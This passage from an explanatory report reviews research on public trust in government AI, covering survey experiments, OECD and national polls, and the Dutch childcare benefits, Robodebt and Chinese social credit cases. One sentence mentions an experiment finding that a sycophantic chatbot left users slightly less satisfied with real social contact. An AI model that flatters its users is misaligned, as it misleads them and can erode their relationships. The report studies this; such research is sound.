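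Having an algorithm as a boss made workers less satisfied and led them to put in less effort. But it had no detectable effect on their support for algorithms in public policy when a seemingly unrelated employer surveyed about 1,500 of them four to seven days later. This held whether or not they had received the better-paid task.

Information changed workers' views on some government uses of AI. Workers rated the tone of expert comments. One group read comments that mostly described AI's benefits, another read comments that mostly described its risks, and a comparison group read about fashion. Days later, those who had read about the benefits were 12 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who had read about the risks were 8 points less likely. Even workers who had started out sceptical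 became more favourable after reading about the benefits. Views on using AI for parole and other decisions about punishing individuals, where support was lowest to begin with, hardly changed.

An experiment lasting a few days is a better test than one lasting a few minutes, but a disappointing job assignment is much less serious than a refused benefit. The experiment also dates from February 2023, when only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and people with more settled views may be harder to influence. Still, if experience with one algorithm does not affect people's views of others, an agency that renews passports quickly may win little support for AI in the courts. News of a failure or a success can spread much further than direct experience, since it reaches people who have never dealt with the agency. In this experiment, favourable information had, if anything, a larger effect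 than unfavourable information.

Margalit and Raviv found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in their initial views, and King's College London quotes Margalit as saying that this may be a temporary opportunity to build a coalition across parties. In Israel, opinion was already divided along political lines. Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, studied 703 people there during a political crisis over government reforms. The centre-left supported AI in government decisions more than the right did, and feared it less, according to Reichman University's *Artificial intelligence in government*. A right-wing coalition was in power at the time, and some of its opponents may have supported AI mainly because they distrusted the ministers AI would replace.

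### Which police agency, and whom it watches

If so, the public's view of an AI system should depend on who runs it. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues tested this with 4,198 American adults in late 2021 and early 2022. Participants read that either their local sheriff's office or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was considering an AI tool. The tool would either predict where crime was likely or review case records for signs of police misconduct. Every version mentioned critics' concerns about errors and privacy.

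On a five-point scale, participants trusted the local sheriff to use the tool responsibly 0.27 points more than the FBI, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. They were also somewhat more willing to pay higher taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share personal data with it. Support for the sheriff's use of the tool was only 0.07 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Average support was slightly below the midpoint for both agencies.

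The preference for the sheriff varied by party. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Most American sheriffs who belong to a party are Republicans, which may explain part of the difference. A national government that hands its AI tools to local offices might therefore gain trust mainly among one party's supporters.

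On average, participants had no preference between a tool that predicts crime and one that detects police misconduct. Schiff and colleagues had expected them to prefer the misconduct tool, especially after recent protests over police violence. Republicans leaned towards predicting crime and Democrats towards detecting misconduct, but strong Democrats supported both uses more than strong Republicans did, even though Democrats rated the police about 16 points lower on a 100-point feeling thermometer. This may be because they distrusted officers' judgement more than they distrusted the software. Compared with other participants, Black participants were slightly less supportive of predictive policing relative to misconduct review, but they did not differ clearly on trust, taxes or sharing data.

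The most worrying result is that telling some participants that the agency lacked the resources and in-house expertise to use the tool fully, although it hoped to have them in future, made no detectable difference to their support or trust. Warranted trust should fall when an agency admits that it is not ready. The wording may have been too mild, since it mentioned no harm to anyone, and some readers may have given the agency credit for honesty. The British participants, who read in detail what happens when expertise disappears, reacted strongly. People may need to see the consequences of weak capacity before they take it into account, and by then the agency may already have harmed someone.

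### AI advice and AI decisions

Another way to reassure people is to let AI advise while humans decide. In an early test published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich gave each of 572 members of a German volunteer panel one of three accounts of how the European Union sets its budget: politicians decided alone, AI decided alone, or AI made proposals that politicians then passed.

Participants rated AI alone about 0.35 points lower than politicians alone on a five-point scale, both for the fairness of the process and for their acceptance of the decision. When AI only made proposals, neither rating differed detectably from the rating for politicians alone. But participants felt that citizens had less say, by 0.26 points when AI advised and 0.49 when it decided. These drops are considerable because the existing process scored only 1.90 out of 5 for citizens' say. AI advice therefore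 didn't reduce the EU's long-standing problem of seeming remote from citizens.

Later findings are largely similar. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Either AI or a citizens' council proposed sites, and a public authority made the final decision. People again felt they had slightly less say when AI was involved, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of the process and the result again did not detectably differ.

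The comparison was demanding for AI because most planning decisions do not involve a citizens' council. People may have felt they had less say partly because the council was missing, rather than because AI was added. The experiment also had no version in which AI decided alone, so it supports the finding about advice but cannot confirm that people reject AI decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, provides more support for that second claim. It found that people tended to be warmer towards AI that assisted humans than towards AI that seemed to replace human judgement, though only 21 of the studies dealt with public administration.

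Lünich and colleagues also tested whether an emergency makes people more accepting of government use of AI. During the energy crisis of 2022, some participants read a quotation from the German economics minister, who called energy a weapon. The quotation did not detectably change how they judged either arrangement. Many people already saw energy as a matter of national security, so they may have learned little from it. Still, the result does not suggest that declaring a crisis would help a government win acceptance for AI.

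The line between advice and decision is less clear in practice than in these scenarios. In the British experiment's bail scenario, the efficient AI gave judges only a risk score. Trust rose by 0.38 points compared with judges working alone, but the feeling of lost control rose by 0.43. In the tax scenario about contestability, a human officially signed every assessment but had no time to check it, and trust fell by 0.57 points. Human sign-off seems to reassure people only if they believe the human really decides. An agency that advertises human oversight while giving officials thirty seconds per case may win unwarranted trust for a while, but could lose it if a timesheet leaked.

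### Telling people that AI was involved

An agency also has to decide whether to tell people that it uses AI. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) reports that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less because disclosure raises doubts about whether using it was legitimate. An official who says that AI helped write a letter may therefore lower the recipient's trust at once. Leaving this out avoids the immediate loss, but recipients who later find out may resent both the use of AI and the secrecy.

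In an invented example, disclosing its use of AI lowers trust in a ministry by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, while exposure after concealment lowers it by 1.5 points. On average, concealment then does less damage only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. With a 10% chance of exposure each year, the total chance is 19% after two years and 27% after three. A minister who expects to leave within two years would therefore lose slightly less trust on average by concealing the system, but would leave a successor with the larger expected loss. Although the figures are invented, this conflict of interest is realistic. Exposure might also reduce trust in other agencies that had been open about their own systems, and the minister has even less reason to consider that damage.

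The finding that disclosure lowers trust is probably compatible with the evidence that people find government algorithms more acceptable when they receive notice, because the two results concern different situations. People who hear nothing about AI may assume that a human did the work, and so be unhappy to learn otherwise. Someone judging a proposed algorithm already knows about the AI and naturally prefers a government that tells the people affected. As more people come to expect AI in every public office, fewer will be reassured when an office doesn't mention it, and disclosure may reduce trust less.

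Concealing the use of AI in decisions about benefits, bail or tax makes those decisions harder to contest. A claimant who does not know that a model rejected the claim cannot ask for its error rate or argue that it misread an unusual case. Difficulty in contesting decisions was one of the three problems that lowered trust in the British experiment. Concealment also produces unwarranted trust, because people judge the ministry without knowing something that many of them would consider relevant.

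An agency could learn more from an experiment with its own letters than from another imagined scenario. It could tell every recipient that it uses AI, randomly vary how much the letter explains about the system and the right to appeal, and survey recipients several months later. It could also count how many people appealed and how many appeals succeeded. This would measure reactions to real decisions, after people had had time to forget the wording. It would not measure how much trust an agency loses when it is caught hiding its use of AI, because the agency would first have to deceive people.

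## Surveys of trust in AI and in government

Pollsters can ask people about their actual government, whereas participants in scenario experiments judge an imaginary agency. Some pollsters have repeated the same questions for years, so their surveys can show what has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People in several countries have become warier of AI, but their confidence in how governments handle data and regulate technology has barely changed on average. Hostility between American political camps was growing decades before chatbots.

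### What people expect of government AI

In a 2025 survey across its member countries, the OECD asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) counts a rating of 6 or more as confident.

| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
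| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final decision in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people were confident of none of these outcomes, and 22% were confident of five or six. The OECD calls the first group "very skeptical", but it includes anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question, as well as anyone who answered 0. Up to a quarter of people gave one of these non-committal answers to each question. Many of the 35% may therefore have no firm view, especially since only 40% of people said they understood AI well enough to explain it to others.

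The higher figures for services and costs fit the British experiment, in which efficient AI raised trust until participants read that citizens could hardly challenge it. In the same survey, 52% thought an agency would use their data only for legitimate purposes, 20 points more than the privacy figure for AI. The gap looks like a sign that AI itself worries people, but part of it may reflect a fear of hackers, because the AI question also covers unauthorised access while the other question concerns misuse by the agency.

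Confidence was lowest among people who had reasons to feel left out. Of people with little formal education, 42% were "very skeptical" of the government's AI, as were 40% of people who felt they might face discrimination, compared with 28% of the highly educated. These more sceptical groups also trust their national government less. Older people, by contrast, trust the government slightly more than younger people do, yet 41% of those aged 50 and over were very sceptical of its AI, compared with 24% of those under 30. Their doubts probably have more to do with AI than with the government.

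### Trusting people and trusting countries

People who trust their government tend to expect more from its AI, but people in high-trust countries are not consistently more optimistic. More than 40% of people in Norway and Iceland, where trust in institutions is usually high, had low confidence in government AI, as did more than 40% in Latvia and Slovakia. A notably larger share of people in Switzerland and Korea had positive expectations.

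People who trust their government can be more optimistic about its use of AI than their compatriots, even if countries with less trust are more optimistic overall. In an invented example, 70% of people in country A trust the government. Half of them are optimistic about its AI, as are 20% of everyone else, which makes 41% of the population. In country B, only 30% trust the government, but 70% of them are optimistic, as are 40% of everyone else, which makes 49%. Trusting people are 30 points more optimistic than others in both countries, but country B is more optimistic overall. Something other than trust must raise optimism there, and the OECD suggests experience with digital services and cultural attitudes to technology as factors. A highly trusted government therefore cannot assume that its citizens will welcome AI.

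The OECD hopes AI will raise trust by improving services. It links satisfaction with administrative services to 5.4 percentage points more trust in the civil service and 4.1 points more in local government. But people who already trust officials may rate the same service more highly, and so may people who voted for the governing party, whatever service it runs.

Another OECD result suggests that such general goodwill matters. People who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident in an average of 0.39 more of the six AI outcomes than otherwise similar people. The difference was smaller, at 0.25, for people who trusted agencies with their personal data. Climate policy has no bearing on whether a benefits algorithm is fair, so people's answers about climate and AI probably both reflect a broader view of how capable their government is, as the OECD suggests.

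Even at face value, the possible gain in trust from better services is modest. Suppose that satisfying a dissatisfied person yields the full 5.4 points. If AI did this for one person in ten, trust in the civil service would rise by about half a point. A government could test the effect directly by introducing AI in randomly chosen offices and surveying the people who used them.

### The same question in different years

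The OECD surveyed people about personal data in 2021, 2023 and 2025. In the 18 countries that took part each time, the average share of people who expected agencies to use their data legitimately hardly changed. The average share who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately has also been stable since 2023, and was 42% in 2025. Some countries changed much more. Confidence in regulation rose by 12 percentage points in Korea. Confidence in data use rose from 30% to 44% in Japan but fell by at least 5 points in Colombia, Estonia and Greece.

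Opinions of AI itself have been less steady. Forskning.no's *Nordmenn bruker KI mer, men tilliten er fortsatt lav* (2026) describes a study by Øyvind Bugge Solheim and Bernard Enjolras, who interviewed representative samples of Norwegians in 2023 and 2025. Use of AI had grown, but trust in it was still low, and more people feared its consequences for democracy, power and critical thinking. A large share of the participants answered both times, so the researchers could distinguish changes of opinion from differences in who was sampled.

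The OECD found that people who know more about AI are more optimistic about government use of it, but in Norway, wider use of AI did not lead to high trust. The OECD finding compares different people at one moment, and those who learned about AI early may have liked it from the start.

British opinion of AI has also become slightly more negative. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. In the 2026 survey, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, but 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid.

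Insight Intelligence's *Svenska folket och AI 2025* reports that 39% of Swedes in October 2025 were positive about how AI affected them personally, slightly more than in 2023 and 2024 but less than in any year from 2018 to 2022. The drop after 2022 coincides with the arrival of ChatGPT, which may well have caused it. ChatGPT may also have changed what people took "AI" to mean. In 2018 the term might have brought to mind a music recommendation, but by 2023 it was more likely to suggest a program that writes essays.

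In the United States, attitudes improved for two years and then became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Comparisons between American polls need care because responses depend on the options offered. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle option, 37% of people chose it, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned.

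Opinion can look evenly split when a survey offers no middle option. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October and 45% unfavourably. A month earlier the figures were 42% and 51%, so a single poll can be a poor guide to opinion even within the same season. Americans may also be unusually negative about AI. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feeling about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

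### AI as a party issue

If views of AI come to follow party lines, AI could divide people even where nobody uses it to persuade them. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of this in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs. They then used latent class analysis to group respondents by the pattern of their answers instead of by age or income. For example, people who expect both job losses and worse products may form one group.

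The method produced four groups, which *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) calls complementers, substituters, skeptics and uncertains. Complementers think AI will help workers do their jobs, substituters think it will replace workers, skeptics doubt it will have the effects people predict, and uncertains do not know what to expect. Substituters were more likely to support immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. These beliefs also predicted how people voted, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit them. The polling company Focaldata published a guest article on this prospect, titled *AI as the next political divide* (Freedman, 2026).

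Borwein and colleagues published their paper in 2026 but ran the survey in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. A single survey also cannot show whether people chose a party because of their beliefs about AI or took those beliefs from their party. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, no existing dataset follows these beliefs over time. Magistro plans to track them with four surveys of 2,000 people over 18 months.

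Other polls suggest that Republicans have since come to view AI more favourably than Democrats do. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. That difference then disappeared. Prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reproduces a Pew survey in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats gave this answer. In April 2026, a Fox News poll found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. A month later, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats told the Harris Poll that their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, according to Axios (2026).

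These pollsters asked different questions, so their figures cannot show how large the reversal was. But *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found a similar change in a survey that repeatedly asks American workers the same questions. Until the end of 2025, Democrats and Republicans did not differ detectably in how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. By early 2026, they differed by 4.2 percentage points.

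Axios suggests two explanations. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured his supporters, and young people, who lean left, fear for entry-level jobs. If the first is correct, opinion on AI could swing again with the next president. Personal use seems a weaker explanation. Democrats use AI more at work (27.8% used it at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans), but Bloom and Makridis found that this gap disappeared once they controlled for education, industry and occupation.

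For now, AI divides Americans less than older issues do. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. The partisan gap was 65 points on AI regulation, compared with 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation. On AI, 24% of people thought the two would have done roughly the same, compared with 7% on immigration. A 65-point gap is still very large, but it probably reflects feelings about Harris and Trump more than views on AI.

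Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. A few weeks later, Navigator Research found a small Democratic lead, with many people trusting neither party. Some policies have support on both sides. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found similar support for more regulation regardless of party, and Northeastern University reports that retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI was popular across party lines in the United States and Canada.

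Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, is the most visible agreement. Rothschild describes both parties as struggling with the issue before the 2026 midterm elections. In Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley call public resistance an emerging "binding constraint" on construction. Agreeing on an issue need not make people like each other more. Neighbours from different parties who campaign together against a data centre might well come to trust each other, but a poll about the data centre would not measure that trust.

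Such agreement can also rest on shared distrust. *UK Compass*, a British survey, tested several ways of presenting AI regulation to supporters of the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. The only one that appealed to both presented regulation as a way to rein in the power of billionaires who own technology companies. A campaign with this message might unite two hostile groups, but it would do so by turning them against a third.

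In *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (2026), the historian Stephen Mihm expects chatbots to bring people closer by giving everyone similar middle-of-the-road answers, much as a few television networks did in the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks this could also create a new kind of groupthink. The comparison depends on people continuing to use similar chatbots, and the simulations by Törnberg and colleagues suggest that political audiences could instead cause the models to diverge.

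### AI companions and loneliness

Chatbots may also change how people get on with friends and neighbours. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) found that 16% of American adults in July 2025 said they had used AI for companionship. Gallup later surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. 404 Media reported in November 2026 that a third had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. However, about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

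AI companion use could be linked with loneliness even if the companions had no effect on it. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 100 of the 340 users (29%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 660 non-users (15%). In a survey, users would be almost twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, only because lonely people were more likely to try a companion. An outside event, such as moving to a new town, could also create the link by making people both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

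Experiments can separate these explanations, and the one by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that a sycophantic chatbot can make people slightly less satisfied with their real social contact. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same young people every few months to see whether loneliness usually came before or after they began using an AI companion.

Loneliness is also different from distrust, since a student with no close friends may still believe that most strangers are honest. To find out whether AI companions affect social trust, pollsters would have to ask people who use them whether most people can be trusted.

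### Whether trust fell when AI arrived

Americans' feeling thermometer ratings of the other party had been falling since the late 1970s, so they offer little support for the idea that generative AI has already damaged cohesion. If it had, trust should have fallen faster after 2022 than before. Social media algorithms, an earlier kind of AI, may have contributed to the later part of the decline, but not to its start.

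In Britain, some divisions eased in the years when chatbots arrived. King's College London's *UK's changing culture wars* reports that the share of people who saw tension between the two sides of the Brexit debate fell between 2020 and 2023, from 83% to 64% among those who had voted to remain in the European Union and from 75% to 51% among those who had voted to leave. Perceived tension over immigration then rose sharply by 2025, while tension between supporters of different parties was still below its 2020 level. If AI had weakened trust in general, most of these figures should have risen together. The uneven pattern looks more like a response to political events, though AI-generated content could have inflamed the argument over immigration.

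Comparing countries would be a stronger test. If social trust fell from 60% to 56% in a country where most people use AI every day, and from 40% to 36% in one where few do, AI would be an unlikely cause, because trust fell by 4 points in both. If trust had fallen by 4 points in the first country and not at all in the second, AI would be a plausible cause. Even then, countries that adopt AI quickly tend to be richer and better educated, and something else that affected such countries at the same time may have lowered trust.

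The OECD's figures give only hints about how government use of AI affects trust. Estonia began work on an AI assistant for public services in 2022, and confidence in how its agencies use data has since fallen by at least 5 points. But confidence fell by at least as much in Greece and Colombia, and it rose in Australia, Canada and Switzerland. The figures also measure confidence in government, so they are weak evidence of whether people trust one another.

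All these surveys could easily miss a slow effect. If pollsters question 2,000 people in each of two years, a change of less than about 3 percentage points could be due to chance. If AI reduced trust by half a point a year, the decline would take six years to reach 3 points, and ChatGPT has been available for only four. Stable averages are therefore good evidence that trust has not suddenly collapsed on the questions the OECD asks, but a gradual decline could already have begun.

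## Cases of automated government and social credit

A scandal can ruin thousands of families without measurably changing trust in a national survey. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that for several years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people who received childcare benefit as deliberate fraudsters. That is about 0.2% of Dutch adults. Even if all of them had stopped trusting the government, the national figure would have fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points, unless people who had only read about the case lost trust too. Inquiries and court records seldom measure trust, but they can show how a system caused harm and how much of that harm was due to the software.

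### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can receive a benefit that covers most of the cost of childcare. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International describes a model that the tax authority introduced in 2013 to help decide which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score. One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see why they had scored so highly.

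The model only selected people for investigation, and officials and the law determined what happened next. NL Times (2020) reports that from 2012, officials regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share. Dual nationality was also grounds for suspicion. Officials stopped the benefit without giving reasons and demanded that parents repay what they had already received.

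The Dutch authority often demanded that parents repay their entire childcare benefit. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000, of which the benefit covered €9,000. If the parents could prove only €900 of the €1,000 they were supposed to pay themselves, they owed the authority the whole €9,000. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother, Gerda, whom the authority ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. When she and her partner fell behind, the penalties rose from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two young daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though that figure does not show how often the debts were the reason.

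The algorithm was not to blame for all 26,000 cases. Many families would have been in trouble even without it, because a separate anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies at once. In 2014, that team stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used a single agency in Eindhoven.

Parents could appeal, but they had to answer an accusation nobody had explained, and judges accepted the all-or-nothing rule. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, abandoned that rule only in October 2019. Parliament had demanded a crackdown after news broke in 2013 that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits.

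In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part (Dutch News, *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. A second inquiry examined why the fraud policy had been so harsh. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and Law"; Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), found fault with all three branches of the state and warned that the same thing could happen again.

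The committee's chair, van Nispen (2024), said when presenting the second report that some victims' trust in the state could not be repaired. The scandal's effect on everyone else's trust is harder to determine. Dutch surveys show trust in national politics rising at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and falling steeply from 2021. The scandal may well have contributed to the fall, but so may the lockdowns and the longest coalition talks in Dutch history. Rutte's party won the most seats again in March 2021, two months after the resignation, so many voters either did not blame it or cared more about something else.

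The tax authority had not deserved whatever trust it lost. The loss would do further damage if parents became too afraid of mistakes to claim money they were entitled to.

The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos, reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the findings. At the standard payment of €30,000 each, that comes to €600 million. A strict test for compensation would have cost less but would again have required people to prove their innocence to the authority that had wrongly accused them.

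### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's welfare agency ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. But the tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Where the two sets of records disagreed, the agency could spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights and treat the average as the person's real income. If that average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the agency raised a debt against them, as barnoldlaw (2023), a legal blog, explains.

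This example, with invented figures and a simplified benefit rule, shows how an honest person could end up owing money. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight from January to June, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Her former employer has told the tax office only her total earnings for the year.

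| Per fortnight, January to June | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850. A 10% penalty brings it to A$6,435.

Income averaging works only for people whose earnings hardly vary, and few people on benefits have such steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that about 500,000 people began receiving Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, during the 2015–16 financial year, and 325,000 stopped. Almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income from them.

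Before Robodebt, officials sometimes used averaging, but they also contacted recipients, examined files and used their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the agency sent recipients an income figure and left it to them to disprove it. Self-Employed Australia reproduces the passage in which the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, describes this change. Anyone who could not produce evidence, such as payslips from years earlier, faced a debt and possibly the penalty, which the system added automatically. The agency could take the money from current benefits or tax refunds, and it used private debt collectors.

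In its final report of July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission found that averaging produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. It also heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides, and found evidence that senior officials knew it was unlawful, according to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*.

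Compensation has come in two stages. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Commission's evidence about senior officials then led lawyers to reopen the case, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, but most of this is money it had no right to and has either repaid or stopped demanding. The new payments will be tax-free and are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

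Robodebt used a calculation simple enough to do by hand, with no model that learned from data, so it was not AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that government computers have applied fixed rules to benefits for decades. The case still matters for AI because automation let the agency repeat a bad calculation without anybody examining the file. According to press reports at the time, the agency went from about 20,000 interventions a year to 20,000 a week.

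The case also weakens the idea that people can stop a harmful system once they understand it. Critics understood averaging early on. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it until November 2019. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency accepted the rulings for the people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. By not challenging the rulings in court, it avoided a public judgment that would have covered every case.

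Australians' general confidence in how agencies handle data shows little sign of lasting damage. It rose between the OECD's 2021 and 2025 surveys, a period that included the Royal Commission. But the scheme had ended before the first survey, so the rise could be a recovery from an earlier fall.

### What a better algorithm would have changed

Each scandal had several causes, and correcting one would have had different effects in the two countries. The table gives a rough judgement of what would probably have happened if just one thing had been different.

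| Single change | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate tool | Fewer honest families investigated, but small errors still ruinous | Few false debts |
| A fair law, properly applied | A missing €100 costs about €100 | No debts based on averaging alone |
| Less political pressure for savings or severity | More room for officials to be lenient | Probably an earlier end |
| An effective appeal | An end to the all-or-nothing rule years sooner | One binding ruling stops the scheme |

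A perfectly accurate fraud model would have helped Australians with honest records, because the calculation itself produced the false debts. In the Netherlands, such a model would still have flagged families for a minor mistake on a form, and officials would still have reclaimed their entire benefit. An effective appeal would have helped in both countries. This fits the British experiment in which trust fell when participants read that citizens could hardly challenge the government's AI. But neither scandal was an example of what Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success", because neither tool had first gained public support by improving the service.

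The Royal Commission recommended that people have a clear way to get automated decisions reviewed and that departments explain on their websites that they use automation, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. However, the tribunal's rulings could have ended Robodebt only if the agency had also applied each successful challenge to everyone in the same position.

### China's social credit systems

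While the Dutch and Australian agencies wanted to recover money, China's government set out to change how people behave. In 2014 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for a "social credit system" that would reward trustworthy conduct, punish untrustworthy conduct and build a culture of sincerity. The system is the closest large-scale example of value-based social engineering, and trust was one of the values it was supposed to instill.

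China has no single national score for each citizen, although many people outside the country believe that an AI system assigns one. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) describes a variety of systems run by companies and local governments, covering businesses, social organisations and government agencies as well as individuals. Part of the confusion came from Sesame Credit, a score that an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba offered its customers. Those with high scores could rent a bicycle or a hotel room without a deposit, but Sesame Credit was a commercial loyalty and credit scheme and never became a government rating of citizens.

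Some Chinese local governments gave residents points. In the best-known pilot, in the city of Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000 points, gained more for things like volunteering and lost them for offences such as traffic violations. Officials did much of the work by hand, compiling records.

Blacklists have had harsher consequences. The largest lists people who have disobeyed a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt the court believes they can afford. They cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, and courts reported blocking millions of such purchases by 2019. *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, a research brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre, reports that in local systems, protesting or spreading unapproved information online can count against a person's record, and that some cities punish poor records with restrictions on travel or internet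 use.

What a social credit system penalises matters for social cohesion. A list of people who refuse to pay court-ordered debts may help strangers do business with each other. A record used to penalise protest mainly protects the government and may make neighbours more careful about what they say to each other.

### What Chinese approval means

When Kostka surveyed Chinese internet users in 2018, about 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. Approval was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. Good Authority explains that these groups had more to gain from perks such as fast hotel check-in, and tended to see the systems as a way to improve life and encourage honesty. 76% of respondents said a general lack of trust in Chinese society was a problem. They hoped social credit would help them avoid swindlers and punish firms that cheat or pollute.

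That 76% is surprising, because more than 60% of Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey say that most people can be trusted, one of the highest figures anywhere. Both answers may be sincere, since researchers have found that people in China tend to picture a narrower circle than Westerners do when they hear "most people". Someone may trust colleagues and neighbours and still worry that an unknown shopkeeper is selling fake milk powder.

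Approval also depends on what people know. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) tested this on 750 college students in three regions. Some learned that the state could use the system for repression, and others read about its role in keeping social order. Learning about repression cut support by 12%, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, while the message about order had no detectable effect. The students had probably heard that message many times already, since only 2.8% of 650 state media reports on social credit contained anything negative.

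Among the same students, and in a separate survey of 2,028 internet users across the country, people who knew about social credit through state media supported it more. This link is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who already support the government may pay more attention to its media, but the two findings are consistent. If support falls once people learn how a system can be used against them, some of the original support was due to ignorance and was unwarranted.

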